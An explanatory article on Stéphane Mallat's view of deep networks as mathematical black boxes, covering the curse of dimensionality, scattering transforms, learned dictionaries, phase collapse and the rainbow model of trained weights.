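# Stéphane Mallat on deep networks as black boxes and how mathematics could explain them

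## What does Stéphane Mallat mean by calling deep networks black boxes?

Stéphane Mallat is a French applied mathematician who works on signal processing and neural network theory. He first became known for his work on wavelets, which are brief oscillations used as filters to measure how a signal varies at one scale, place and orientation. As a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania in the 1980s, Mallat connected the mathematician Yves Meyer's wavelets with a practical question about changing the resolution of images. This led to a general theory for constructing wavelets and a fast algorithm that rewrites an image of millions of pixels as a sum of far fewer wavelets. The JPEG 2000 image compression standard builds on that work. In 2008, according to CNRS News' *Stéphane Mallat, a pioneer bridging mathematics and computer science* (2025), Mallat came across Yann LeCun's results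 with deep neural networks and saw them as a paradigm shift. He has held the chair of data science at the Collège de France in Paris since 2017, and in 2025 the CNRS, France's national research organisation, gave him its Gold Medal.

For years Mallat has told lecture audiences and interviewers that deep networks work well and nobody knows why. He calls them black boxes, but his complaint is narrower than the phrase suggests, since anyone who has a network's file can look inside it.

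### How a deep network computes and learns

A deep network is a function made of many layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of offsets b, and applies a simple non-linear step ρ to every number that results. A common choice is ρ(u) = max(u, 0), which turns negative values into zero. The next layer does the same to the output of the one before, so that a network with J layers computes

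f̂(x) = W_J ρ( … ρ(W₂ ρ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) … ) + b_J.

For a photograph, x holds the brightness of each pixel and f̂(x) might be a score for "dog" and a score for "cat".

The engineers train the network on examples instead of writing rules about ears or whiskers. They collect inputs xᵢ for which they know the right answer yᵢ, and start from random weights. They measure the average error on these examples, change every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeat this many times, a procedure called gradient descent. They hope the network will generalise, meaning that it will give right answers on inputs that were not among the examples.

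### What Mallat has said, and when

Mallat first taught a course on deep networks at the Collège de France in early 2019. He summarised it in *Sciences des données* (Mallat, 2022), where he separated three questions: whether any setting of the weights makes the network a good approximation of the true function f, whether gradient descent finds such a setting, and why weights tuned on the examples also work on other data. The theorems then known answered the second and third questions, on optimisation and generalisation, only in simplified cases, often far from the conditions in which people use these networks. Mallat concluded that the mathematical understanding of deep networks remained essentially an open problem.

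The phrase "black boxes" comes from a May 2020 Simons Foundation interview, *Deconstructing Machine Learning’s Black Box*. "They work well, but we don't know what's being learned," Mallat said, so the networks do not help scientists understand the phenomena they predict. He said that, as a result, one also can neither interpret the results nor guarantee their robustness. An engineer can count a network's errors on a million test images, but a guarantee would have to cover images that nobody has tried. In an undated statement on the website of Prairie, a Paris institute for AI research, Mallat also says that networks "remain a black box" and proposes research into simplifying their architectures while keeping their performance.

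In July 2022 Mallat gave a talk, *Mathematical mysteries of deep neural networks* (put online in 2025), to a joint congress of the American, European and French mathematical societies. In the abstract, he acknowledges that "we mostly do not understand the underlying mathematics" that lets networks handle very large numbers of variables.

By 2025, Mallat could say more precisely which parts of a deep network remained unexplained. He told CNRS News that networks begin by computing a wavelet transform, much as neurophysiologists have found in the first visual areas of the brain and in the cochlea of the ear. Deeper in the network, some neurons respond only to very specific things, such as a face or a melody. It is as if the deep layers used very rich and specialised dictionaries (sets of elementary patterns whose weighted sums represent the data), and Mallat said that scientists still understand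 the properties of these dictionaries poorly. His remarks give an account of the first layers and a conjecture about the rest. They are more modest than the article's statement that he laid the mathematical foundations for deep learning models, and they are a better guide to how much has been explained.

### The engineer's understanding and the mathematician's

Mallat explained what "understanding" means here in the opening lecture of the 2020 course. Two people who attended wrote it up. Campagne (2020), in *Notes et commentaires au sujet des conférences de S. Mallat*, dates the lecture to 22 January, while Edwige Cyffers's account, Mallat and Cyffers (2020), *Modèles multi-échelles et réseaux de neurones convolutifs*, is dated 21 January. Both are notes, not transcripts, and Campagne warns of possible errors, so the wording is the note-takers' own, but they agree on the main distinction.

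Mallat said that an engineer understands a learning system completely, because the engineer has specified the architecture and training algorithm in full detail and nothing in the system evolves or thinks on its own. A mathematician looking at the same system cannot explain where its ability to generalise comes from or say when it will be accurate on an arbitrary new input. Both are right, because they are answering different questions. A patient person could recompute every step from pixels to "cat" by hand without learning why the same weights should recognise a cat in a new image.

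Cyffers's notes include an example from audio. In 2018, Luo and Mesgarani built a network that separates mixed sounds, which had seemed impossible. A hearing aid must do this to amplify one voice without amplifying the noise. Nobody knew how the network did this, except that its first layer resembled a spectrogram, a chart of which frequencies are present at each moment.

In a second case, from quantum chemistry, chemists had trained networks to predict the energy of molecules from examples, but could not find in them the Schrödinger equation from which a physicist would start. Mallat took some encouragement from this, because if a network can compute the energy, then the energy is probably a simpler function of the atoms' arrangement than people had assumed, and one can go back to the physics and ask why. Campagne's notes describe learning systems used this way as tools for exploring complexity.

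Three practical troubles follow from the missing theory, according to both sets of notes:

- **Robustness.** Learning systems are often unstable, with errors that could be dramatic in a self-driving car or in medicine. A change to an image that no human eye would notice can be enough to make a network misclassify it.
- **Efficiency.** Training takes a great deal of data, time and energy, and nobody could say whether so much was necessary. Campagne gives 100,000 to a million examples as typical. Newborns, by contrast, learn to recognise hands in about ten days, as Cyffers reports.
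- **Control.** The word has nothing to do here with keeping an AI system obedient. It means knowing which architecture suits which problem and what each part of it contributes. For want of a theory, engineers find out by trial, and Campagne's notes put this at 99% of the time spent on design.

Mallat made control the centre of the 2020 course.

### The curse of dimensionality

Training examples never fill the space of possible inputs, because that would take too many examples. If they did, the network could answer by averaging over the nearest known cases, and generalisation would be no great mystery.

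The number of examples needed to cover a space at a fixed spacing grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem called the curse of dimensionality. If each variable lies between 0 and 1 and examples are spaced 0.1 apart in every direction, one variable requires 10 examples, two require 100, and d require 10^d. Ten variables require ten billion examples, and eighty require as many as a common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million variables.

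The 2019 course summary contains the general version. Suppose that all one knows about f is that it is Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant C

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ C‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′,

so that the answer cannot change too abruptly as the input changes. To be sure of guessing f(x) with an error below ε, one wants a known example within a distance ε/C of x. Having one available wherever x may fall takes a number of examples that grows like ε^(−d). Halving the permitted error multiplies that number by 2^d. A cleverer algorithm does not help, because f could have a small bump in any region without an example, and no method can detect a bump it has no data about.

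Yet networks trained on a million photographs do recognise new ones. Mallat infers that the functions they approximate must be far more regular than the Lipschitz condition requires, and that the networks somehow exploit this extra regularity. One type of architecture also handles vision, speech, translation, molecules and Go, so these problems probably share some forms of regularity, which mathematicians have yet to describe.

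The 2020 lecture also covered another possible escape. The inputs that occur in practice may lie in a small part of the cube, a set with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, and then the examples only have to cover that part. According to Cyffers's notes, this is true of images of handwritten digits but not of an arbitrary photograph, such as one taken in the lecture hall. The notes include no measurement to support the claim about photographs. That claim matters to the argument because the more concentrated the data are, the less hidden regularity f must have.

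Mallat discusses this in terms of prior information, meaning what one knows about a problem before learning starts. This information defines a class H of candidate functions in which the algorithm searches for an approximation of f. Strong prior information makes H small, so the algorithm needs few examples. With no prior information, H contains every function and the curse of dimensionality applies in full. But prior information is never quite exact, and if H is too small it may contain nothing close to f, so at some point a larger class is better.

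Until about 2010, researchers in the field leaned heavily towards strong assumptions. They designed by hand a representation φ(x), a list of measurements that they believed relevant, and left only the last step to learning:

f̂(x) = sign(⟨w, φ(x)⟩ + b).

This is a weighted vote over the measurements, with the weights w and the threshold b fitted to the examples. A deep network is near the other extreme because it learns φ too. In this picture, the difficult part of a problem is finding the φ that makes a simple vote sufficient. Mallat advised students to begin with their own representation and get as far as they could with a linear vote. Once stuck, they should train something more complex and look at what it had learned that was not in their prior information. He treats the black box in roughly the same way in his research.

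### Three forms of regularity

What kind of regularity could it be? Mallat looks for three: separation of scales, symmetry and sparsity. (The 2020 lecture added evolution over time as a sort of principle above the others.)

Separation of scales is an idea from physics. Suppose d particles all interact, and we want the total effect on one of them. We have to treat its close neighbours individually, but we can group particles farther away, with larger groups at greater distances. If the groups double in size with distance, about log₂ d groups are enough. For a million particles, that is roughly 20 quantities instead of a million. In an early 2024 interview with Giulia Foffano of the International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste (Foffano, *Physics and Machine Learning*), Mallat applied this idea to images. We can think of each pixel as a particle, and recognising a dog then means working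 out which structures the particles form through their interactions. A face has a coarse outline, the eyes have a position relative to the face, and the pupils have a position relative to the eyes. A strict tree of parts within parts is usually too rigid to describe how scales interact, so Mallat uses wavelets for this. Networks have a similar structure, since neurons in later layers draw on wider and wider areas of the image.

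A symmetry is an operation g on the input that does not change the answer, so f(g·x) = f(x) for every x. A bottle is still a bottle when it moves across the picture, and a sentence has the same words when spoken in a higher voice. Each symmetry reduces what the network has to learn from examples. If a problem in the plane does not change under rotation, for instance, one can drop the angle from the list of variables. LeCun's convolutional networks have one symmetry by design, because they use the same weights at every position in the image. Numerical experiments suggest that training adds others, since the values the network computes vary less and less under such changes in deeper layers. In the 2019 summary, Mallat listed the link between learned coefficients and groups of symmetries as an open question.

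Sparsity means that a few elementary patterns from a large dictionary are enough to describe any one input. A melody, for example, is a succession of notes, and at any moment most of the possible notes are silent. In a network, the sign of sparsity is that most neurons output zero most of the time. In 2019, Mallat left open whether a network learns a dictionary and whether it computes f from a sparse description in that dictionary. His 2025 remark to CNRS News that deep layers behave "as if" they held dictionaries suggests that he now leans towards yes.

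The three are not equally well supported. Separation of scales and symmetry have long been used in physics, independently of neural networks, and convolutional networks are designed to have translation symmetry. Sparsity in the deep layers is closer to a guess made from outside the network. Finding any of these regularities in the data or the network does not prove that the network generalises because of it. Mallat tests the link by building networks from operations that have these properties by construction, chiefly wavelet scattering transforms and learned dictionaries, and seeing how much of the performance remains.

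### Language models, and the risks of AI

Most of these examples are pictures, sounds and molecules, but Mallat's teaching included language from the beginning. The 2019 course covered machine translation and sentence generation, and its summary lists language among the fields where scales separate. Since then the teaching has moved from recognition to generation. The 2024 course returned to the question "why it works", this time for models that generate data by score diffusion, which removes noise step by step (*Notes and Comments on S. Mallat’s Lectures at Collège de France (2024)*). The abstract that opens the 2025 course, Mallat's *Data Generation in AI*, describes the problem as estimating a probability distribution from examples with many variables, so the earlier difficulty of having many variables applies to generation too.

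Mallat's diagnosis has barely changed. In 2020 he called machine learning "very much an empirical field", and in the 2024 interview "essentially driven by experiments". CNRS Images' *Médaille d'or 2025* (2025), a short film made for the medal, includes the recollection that the performance of deep networks was "as spectacular as it was poorly understood". But neither the film nor the CNRS News portrait discusses language models, and the 2024 interview mentions language only in passing, so quoting any of them as a judgment on chatbots would be a stretch.

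Mallat's short book for general readers, *Mathématiques de l’Intelligence pas si Artificielle*, was published by CNRS Editions on 10 September 2026. The publisher advertises it as a story of how ideas continued from symbolic systems and wavelets to present-day AI. FA (2026), who reviewed it for the website Littéramath, describes it as a mixture of popular science and memoir that ends with a plea for teaching. Neither description makes clear whether Mallat thinks language models are more or less of a black box.

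Mallat has spoken only briefly about the dangers of AI. He told CNRS News that AI brings remarkable advances, for example in medicine, but that like any technology it also carries risks, and he named privacy and military use. He thinks it is crucial to control and regulate AI, and he does not want to leave that to governments alone, since everyone will have to adapt. He says this takes "understanding AI, and not mythologizing it", so he founded MathAData, a programme that teaches high-school mathematics through practical AI problems. In these remarks he does not mention AI systems escaping human control, the worry behind much of AI safety research. The danger he connects with the black box, in the 2020 lecture, is more ordinary. A system may perform well in tests and then fail badly in a car or a hospital, and there is no theory to predict when.

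## Can a network built from scattering transforms and learned dictionaries be understood?

Mallat's alternative to the black box starts with the scattering transform, which has the layers of a deep network but uses filters that are all fixed in advance instead of learned. This makes it possible to prove mathematical properties of the network. It does well on handwritten digits but badly on photographs. Mallat's group then spent several years adding as little learning as they could to find out what was missing.

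### Filter, modulus, average, repeat

*Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (Bruna and Mallat, 2012) constructs the scattering transform for images. Let x(u) be the brightness of an image at position u. The transform starts from one wavelet ψ, whose values sum to zero. Rotating and rescaling ψ gives a family of filters ψ_λ, where λ stands for a scale and an orientation. Convolving the image with a filter, written x ⋆ ψ_λ, means sliding the filter across the image and computing a weighted sum of the pixels under it at every position. The result is close to zero where the brightness is even and large at edges that match the filter's width and direction.

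We want measurements that stay the same when the object moves. Averaging over a window nearly achieves this if the move is small compared with the window. But the average of x ⋆ ψ_λ over the whole image is always zero, because the positive and negative swings cancel, so a non-linear step has to come first. The wavelets take complex values, so each output has a size and a phase, which is roughly where the oscillation is in its cycle. The transform keeps the size, or modulus, and drops the phase. Bruna and Mallat wanted a step that commutes with deformations, preserves the signal's energy and never moves two signals further apart, and only the modulus meets all three conditions (up to a constant phase).

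With φ_J for a smooth averaging window about 2^J pixels wide, the coefficients of orders zero, one and two are

S₀x = x ⋆ φ_J

S₁x(λ₁) = |x ⋆ ψ_λ₁| ⋆ φ_J

S₂x(λ₁, λ₂) = ||x ⋆ ψ_λ₁| ⋆ ψ_λ₂| ⋆ φ_J.

Order zero is a blurred copy of the image. Order one measures how much the image varies near each point at each scale and orientation, much like the descriptors engineers designed by hand before deep learning. Averaging loses the arrangement of that variation inside the window, and order two recovers part of it by filtering |x ⋆ ψ_λ₁| again before averaging. Campagne's notes on the 2020 course give the example of a note with tremolo. After long averaging, its first-order coefficients still show the harmonics but not the tremolo, while its second-order coefficients are large at exactly the tremolo's frequency.

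Scattering orders above two carry very little energy, and most applications stop at two. With three scales and eight orientations, orders zero through two give 1 + 24 + 192 = 217 numbers at each position.

### What the mathematics guarantees

The Fourier transform splits a signal into pure frequencies. Its modulus also gives measurements that don't depend on the signal's position, but small deformations can change them a lot. For example, a 100 Hz tone lasting ten seconds appears in the Fourier transform as a line about 0.1 Hz wide. Squeezing the recording by 1% moves the line to 101 Hz, ten widths away, so the two spectra barely overlap and the recordings appear almost unrelated. The shift grows with frequency, so at 10,000 Hz the same squeeze moves the line by 100 Hz.

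Wavelets avoid this because their bands widen in proportion to frequency. A filter one octave wide might cover 70 to 140 Hz, so a 1% shift from 100 to 101 Hz stays well inside it. At 10,000 Hz the band is a hundred times wider, so a shift to 10,100 Hz stays inside it too. Sound needs finer filters, often eight or more per octave, but with eight per octave each band is still about 9% wide.

Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, turned this into a theorem. Describe a deformation by a displacement τ(u) at each point, so that the deformed image is x_τ(u) = x(u − τ(u)). For one round of filtering, rectifying and averaging, written Φ, Campagne's notes give the bound as

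‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C‖x‖ (2^(−J) sup|τ| + sup|∇τ| + sup|Hτ|).

The first term is the size of the shift relative to the averaging window, and it vanishes as the window grows. The second measures local stretching, and for the 1% squeeze it is 0.01 at every frequency. The third measures how abruptly the stretching changes from place to place. Mallat proved this kind of stability for the whole cascade. He also proved that the transform never increases the distance between two signals.

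The proof relies on the fact that deforming a signal and then taking its wavelet transform gives nearly the same result as taking the transform first and then deforming it. Near any point, a small deformation is approximately a small shift in position plus a small change in scale. Averaging removes the effect of the shift in position, and the change in scale leaves an error comparable in size to the stretching.

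The transform's stability does not show that it can tell a dog from a cat, since a measurement that gave zero for every image would also be perfectly stable. Mallat rules out that trivial case by proving that, for suitable wavelets, the transform preserves the signal's total energy, but preserving energy does not necessarily make two classes easy to separate. The stability is also not unique to scattering: *Group-invariant max filtering* (2022) proves a matching bound, without the third term, for a different kind of measurement. The scattering stability theorem helps with classification to the extent that members of a class differ by shifts and small deformations.

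### Digits, textures, molecules, photographs

Campagne's notes report 0.4% error on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, for a scattering transform followed by a simple trained classifier. LeCun's convolutional network, which learns its filters, had the same error. The tie is unsurprising, because 50,000 training examples were enough for the learned filters to match scattering. Scattering helps more when examples are scarce. On a set of 61 materials with only 46 training images each, its error was 0.2%, against 1% for Fourier measurements.

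Plain scattering had 20% error on a second set of textures, which included large rotations and changes of zoom. When a texture rotates, the filter outputs shift by the same angle along the list of orientations. A rotation is therefore another translation, this time along the orientation axis, and wavelets and an average along that axis can handle it in the same way. This reduced the error to 0.6%. It also suggested a purpose for combining the outputs of different filters, or channels, which ordinary networks do and plain scattering does not.

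The method also worked in chemistry. The network received a molecule as a set of point charges, and a linear fit on the scattering coefficients predicted its energy with an error of about 0.5 kcal/mol. This accuracy was similar to that of fully trained networks and of the usual approximate solutions of the Schrödinger equation. The notes qualify this result slightly because the molecules had at most 29 atoms, including at most nine heavy ones, and they compare the task to MNIST.

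Scattering failed on photographs of objects. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks, an ordinary network had about 7% error, while scattering stalled at 20% even with every known symmetry built in. Two cats differ in pose, fur and background, and no rotation or small deformation turns one into the other.

Campagne's notes give scattering an error rate of about 60% on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in a thousand classes. They compare this with 16.4% for AlexNet, the trained network that made deep learning famous in 2012, and 26% for the best earlier methods. The 60% is evidently top-1 error, which counts how often the first guess is wrong, while the other two figures are top-5 error, which counts how often the right label is missing from the first five guesses. *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*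 (Zarka, Thiry and colleagues, 2019) reports 58.0% top-1 error and 34.7% top-5 error for scattering. Scattering did do worse than the older methods, but by much less than the notes suggest.

### Adding one learned dictionary

Mallat's diagnosis in 2020 was that object recognition needs patterns, such as the ears of a dog, that no known symmetry supplies. These have to come from data. To keep the mathematics simple, Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (a group that included Mallat) put all of them in a single matrix D, the dictionary, whose columns are patterns of unit length. Let β be the list of scattering coefficients at one place in the image. The network looks for a list of weights α, none of them negative, that solves

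minimise ½‖Dα − β‖² + λ Σ α_m over α ≥ 0.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of β and the second penalises the use of many patterns. A larger λ gives a sparser solution. In the simplest case, where the patterns are at right angles to each other, one can find the solution directly by measuring how much of each pattern β contains, subtracting λ, and replacing negative results with zero. With λ = 1, amounts of 3 and 0.4 become 2 and 0.

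Patterns in a useful dictionary overlap, so one has to iterate. Starting from α₀ = 0, the iterative thresholding algorithm computes

α_(n+1) = ρ(α_n + εDᵀ(β − Dα_n) − ελ), with ρ(u) = max(u, 0).

Each round computes β − Dα_n, the part of β that the current weights don't reproduce, and compares it with every pattern to adjust the weights. It then subtracts the threshold and sets negative values to zero. The step size ε is small. The formula can be rearranged as a matrix applied to α_n, plus an offset, followed by ρ, which is exactly the form of a neural network layer. Twelve iterations make twelve layers, which all share the same D and receive β as an input. Gradient descent can then train D like the weights of any other network, so that its patterns help the final classification.

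The basic algorithm is slow, so Zarka, Thiry and colleagues used a version that begins with a high threshold and lowers it at each layer. After twelve layers, its relative squared error was 0.02, compared with 0.45 for the basic algorithm. They proved that this version converges exponentially fast if the patterns overlap little enough. That condition requires a certain quantity to be below 1/2, but in their trained network it was about 60. Because the theorem does not cover that network, they checked its convergence numerically.

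These are the errors on ImageNet, all with the same type of classifier at the end:

| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering alone | 58.0% | 34.7% |
| Scattering, then learned dictionary | 40.8% | 19.0% |
| The same, with a second learned matrix in place of Dᵀ | 37.2% | 16.3% |
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 20.9% |

Adding one learned dictionary to a scattering transform was enough to outperform AlexNet. Campagne's notes describe a threefold drop in error, from 60% for scattering and 50% for a dictionary alone to 18% for the two together. The paper's results do not support this, because the 60% matches the top-1 error for scattering, the 18% is close to the top-5 error for the combination, and the table has no result for a dictionary alone. On the same measure, the dictionary divides the error by 1.4 (top-1) or 1.8 (top-5), which is still a large gain from one matrix. With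 the second matrix, or with a simpler classifier, the factor reaches 2.1 at most.

The third row of the table shows that freeing the second matrix improves accuracy by about three points, but the layers then no longer solve the minimisation problem, and nobody can say what they compute. Zarka, Thiry and colleagues therefore preferred the less accurate network. That network still ends in a conventional classifier with two hidden layers of 4,096 neurons, which is as opaque as any other. Replacing it with a linear classifier raises top-5 error to 26.3%, worse than AlexNet.

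### From sparsity to phase

The group's next design spread the learning through the network. In *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020) distinguished two ways to make classes easier for a linear classifier to tell apart: moving the class averages further apart, and shrinking the spread of each class around its average. Their network did the first with fixed wavelets and a rectifier, and the second with thresholding in learned dictionaries. At each scale, learned matrices also mixed the channels at each position, leaving the spatial filters unchanged. The network matched the accuracy of ResNet-18, which is much more accurate than AlexNet.

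It still had two kinds of non-linear step, and either might have been doing most of the work. Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2021), in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, separated them. Their network alternates a learned channel-mixing matrix P_j with fixed wavelets W and a modulus:

x_(j+1) = |W P_j x_j|.

The modulus network has no thresholds. It keeps the size of each wavelet coefficient and discards the phase. A second network, built for comparison, keeps the phase and shrinks the size by a learned threshold, as sparse coding would. On CIFAR-10, the modulus network had 11.7% error and the thresholding network had 36.7%, worse than a scattering transform with no learned matrices (27.7%). Three other functions that keep the phase and compress the size had at least 38.5% error.

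Phase matters because it changes when an image moves a little, while the size of the wavelet coefficients stays roughly the same. If a class contains objects at every position, each phase is equally likely and the coefficients average to zero over the class. This holds for every such class, so a linear classifier cannot use the averages to tell classes apart. Thresholding shrinks the coefficients but leaves the phases random, so the averages remain zero. Taking the modulus removes the phases, and the averages can then differ between cats and trucks. Guth and colleagues also argue that repeating the thresholding gains little. A sparse code tends to have very random phases, and they prove that in the extreme case of independent, uniform phases, no further change of basis can make it much sparser.

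Discarding every phase is not best either, since some of them record where things are. Guth and colleagues added connections that pass the untouched coefficients along beside their moduli, and left the next learned matrix to choose. The results of both papers, all with a linear classifier, are:

| Network | CIFAR-10 error | ImageNet top-1 | ImageNet top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scattering | 27.7% | 73.0% | 54.1% |
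| Learned mixing of channels, no thresholds | 12.8% | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| The same, with learned dictionaries and thresholds | 8.0% | 31.4% | 11.6% |
| Phase collapse | 11.7% | 35.9% | 15.2% |
| Phase collapse with extra connections | 7.7% | 30.1% | 11.0% |
| ResNet (20 layers for CIFAR-10, 18 for ImageNet) | 8.8% | 30.2% | 10.9% |

With the same extra connections, the thresholding network's error on CIFAR-10 fell only to 22.5%. Thresholding also did worse in an ordinary ResNet-18 without offsets, whose spatial filters are learned. The ResNet's top-1 error on ImageNet was 50.0% with thresholding and 35.3% with a function that discards signs, the real-number counterpart of phase.

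This weakens the dictionary explanation of 2019. That network took moduli in its scattering stage, and its sparse code allowed no negative weights, so every iteration discarded signs as well as small values. Guth and colleagues think losing the signs made such networks accurate. They tested new architectures, not the 2019 network, so applying their conclusion to it is an inference, but I expect it to hold given the size of the gaps. On his website, Guth describes *Phase collapse in neural networks* (2022) as comparing a theory based on sparsity with one based on symmetry, and says the results favored symmetry.

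Sparsity still plays a smaller role. The average modulus of a set of wavelet coefficients measures how sparse they are, and the learned matrices P_j seem to form combinations of channels that are sparser for some classes than for others. Thresholding also helps once another operation has removed the phases, as the second and third rows show. *Phase Collapse* claims that removing phase is "both necessary and sufficient", but tests on two image collections and one family of architectures can't establish that.

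### Which parts are understood

Mathematicians can write down what the wavelets, the modulus and the averages do and prove how each responds to a shift or a stretch. The sparse code is understood as the solution of a known problem, at least while its two matrices are tied together. But nobody has explained why the 2,048 patterns in the 2019 dictionary are the right ones for ImageNet, or what training has encoded in the channel-mixing matrices. Zarka, Guth and Mallat call this a major open issue, and without an answer they cannot say which classification problems suit their network. In his notes, Campagne similarly acknowledges that the gain from putting a dictionary after scattering is not well explained. Scattering presumably removes enough variation for a dictionary of manageable size to handle the rest, but there is no good mathematical model of this effect.

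Most of the network's accuracy therefore comes from the part that has not been explained. The fully explained network gets 73% of ImageNet wrong on its first guess, and adding learned matrices reduces that error to 30%. The experiments still improve understanding, because they show that a network can reach this accuracy without learning its spatial filters from photographs. The learning that remains unexplained is in matrices that mix channels at a single point.

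Zarka, Guth and Mallat wanted to explain neural collapse, the tendency of a network trained for long enough to map all training images of a class to nearly the same point. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) argues that this is mainly a fact about optimisation, since the collapse can fail to occur on test images. If so, explaining how a network separates the training classes would not answer Mallat's main question, which is how it generalises. Researchers were still describing neural collapse in late 2026. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that the pattern of correlations between neurons becomes more variable within each class even as the outputs of the last layer converge.

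These scores are now dated. ResNet-18 was the smallest of its family in 2015, and the 152-layer version has a top-5 error of 5.9%, about half that of the best structured networks here. By 2026 the leading systems are general-purpose models that discuss images in words, and classifying photographs into a thousand categories no longer distinguishes them. Phase collapse has been shown at the scale of ResNet-18, and it is unclear how much of it carries over to these general-purpose models. Mallat and Guth have since studied the weights of ordinary trained networks, using a model called the rainbow network.

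## What has the same mathematics revealed about ordinary trained networks?

In the 2020 lecture, Mallat explained why looking inside a trained network tells us so little. We can hardly say what kind of knowledge AlexNet has acquired, and Mallat and Cyffers report that we cannot learn this from the weights because they depend on the initialisation. If we train the same architecture twice on the same photographs from two random starts, we get two networks of about equal accuracy whose weights look unrelated. Some of what is in a weight matrix must therefore be due to chance. Mallat and three colleagues later found a way to separate much of the effect of chance from what the network learned.

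### Two networks that match after a rotation

The first layer is easy to compare across networks because its inputs are pixels, which mean the same thing in every network. Neurons in the second layer take their inputs from first-layer neurons, which come out differently in each training run. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, consider this random variation a large part of why people call networks black boxes.

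Suppose, for example, that an image produces the activations (3, 4) in network A and (5, 0) in network B. Viewed as arrows, both have length 5, so one is a rotation of the other. A second-layer neuron in A with weights (1, 0) outputs 3. If the same rotation relates the two networks' activations on every image, a second-layer neuron in B with weights (0.6, −0.8) always gives the same output as the neuron in A. Comparing the two neurons' weights without knowing the rotation would not reveal this.

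Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, explain why one rotation should work for all images. They start from random features, meaning a layer whose d neurons draw their weights wᵢ independently from one probability distribution π. To compare two images x and x′, multiply their activations neuron by neuron and take the average:

k̂(x, x′) = (1/d) Σᵢ ρ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩) ρ(⟨wᵢ, x′⟩).

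This is the layer's kernel, a measure of how similar the two images are after passing through it. As d grows, the law of large numbers brings it to a fixed value,

k(x, x′) = E[ρ(⟨w, x⟩) ρ(⟨w, x′⟩)], with w drawn from π.

Similarly, two opinion polls of different people give nearly the same percentages if both samples are large and come from the same population.

When two layers have the same kernel, their activations have the same lengths and the same angles between them, so one set is a rotation of the other (possibly with a reflection). Write φ̂(x) for the activations of the actual layer, divided by √d, and φ(x) for those of an infinitely wide one. The best rotation is

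Â = argmin E‖Âφ̂(x) − φ(x)‖²,

and there is an exact solution. Factor the matrix E[φ(x)φ̂(x)ᵀ] into USVᵀ by the standard singular value decomposition, and then Â = UVᵀ. Guth and colleagues prove that the error left after this alignment shrinks as the layer widens, at a rate that does not depend on the number of input variables. Other researchers had tried to match networks by reordering their neurons one for one, and there the rate does suffer from the curse of dimensionality.

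### A distribution for each layer

The rainbow model extends this to deep networks. Each layer j has its own distribution π_j. The neurons draw their weights from it independently, and the draws then turn to fit the rotation that the previous layer happened to introduce:

W_j = W′_j Â_(j−1), where the rows of W′_j come from π_j.

In the simplest version every π_j is Gaussian with mean zero, and then the covariance matrix C_j determines it completely. The layer becomes

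W_j = G_j Ĉ_j^(1/2), with Ĉ_j = Â_(j−1)ᵀ C_j Â_(j−1).

G_j is pure noise, and everything the layer has learned is in C_j, which describes the directions in which the weights vary and how strongly they vary in each. Engineers call noise with no preferred direction "white" and other noise "coloured", which presumably explains the name "rainbow".

Guth and colleagues prove that sufficiently wide networks compute nearly the same function if their weights are drawn at random from the same distributions. The theorem applies only to networks that follow this model, so experiments are needed to check whether trained networks do.

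### Drawing a new network from an old one's statistics

Most of the experiments used learned scattering networks, which differ from ordinary networks in that their wavelets are fixed and they learn only how to mix channels. Guth and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. They varied the networks' widths by a factor of 64 and measured how well the activations matched after rotation. In the scattering networks, the match improved with width at every layer. In the ResNet, it improved for most layers, but in the last few the remaining error was about as large as the activations, even at the greatest width.

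In the most direct test, Guth and colleagues discarded the weights of a seven-layer scattering network trained on CIFAR-10, kept their covariances, and drew new Gaussian weights one layer at a time. After drawing the first layer, they ran the training images through it, found the rotation that aligned its output with the original layer's, and rotated the next covariance to match before drawing the second layer. At the largest width they tried, the new network classified 85% of test images correctly, against 92% for the original. Retraining the final classifier raised the new network's accuracy to 89%. The gap was wider with narrower layers.

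Those scores alone don't prove that the covariances contain what the network learned, because Guth and colleagues cite a method without learned features that reaches 90%, though most comparable ones stay below 83%. Their second experiment, which followed the weights through training, is more convincing. The cloud of neurons stretched along a few directions, while each neuron largely kept its position relative to the others. In symbols, W_j(t) ≈ W_j(0) Ĉ_j(t)^(1/2), where t is training time. Undoing the stretching nearly recovers the random weights the network started with. This explains Mallat's obstacle in these networks, because the final weights still contain the initial noise, and training has changed the shape of the cloud.

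The stretching affects few directions. In a smaller, three-layer scattering network, about 30 directions carried the useful information in a layer 128 neurons wide, and projecting the weights onto them did not harm accuracy. In the two ImageNet networks, a ResNet-18 and a ten-layer scattering network, the number grew from about 10 in early layers to about 60 in deep ones. Each layer thus squeezes its input into a small space, and the non-linear step spreads it out again. Much of that space can be predicted without labels, because the directions in which a layer's inputs vary most are close to those its weights come to use. The match is weaker in deep layers, where the labels matter more.

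Guth and Ménard then asked whether different data produce the same directions. They trained VGG networks, an ordinary convolutional type, and first examined the small spatial filters that slide over the image. From the second layer on, the same few patterns dominated at every depth, whether the filters were 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide and whether the images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Even training on random labels produced these patterns, slightly distorted. A network cannot learn to classify new images from random labels, so these filters can't explain the difference between generalising and memorising. That fits the scattering experiments, where fixed filters did as well as learned ones. With the filters fixed, the directions for mixing channels were also similar across sets of natural images. This similarity extended well beyond the first few layers, though it was less uniform.

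### Directions instead of neurons

If the Gaussian model holds, each neuron is a random draw, so interpreting a single neuron reveals little about the layer. Another training run would produce different neurons but the same function. The leading directions of the covariance are more worth interpreting, because they belong to the whole layer and, after rotation, reappear from run to run.

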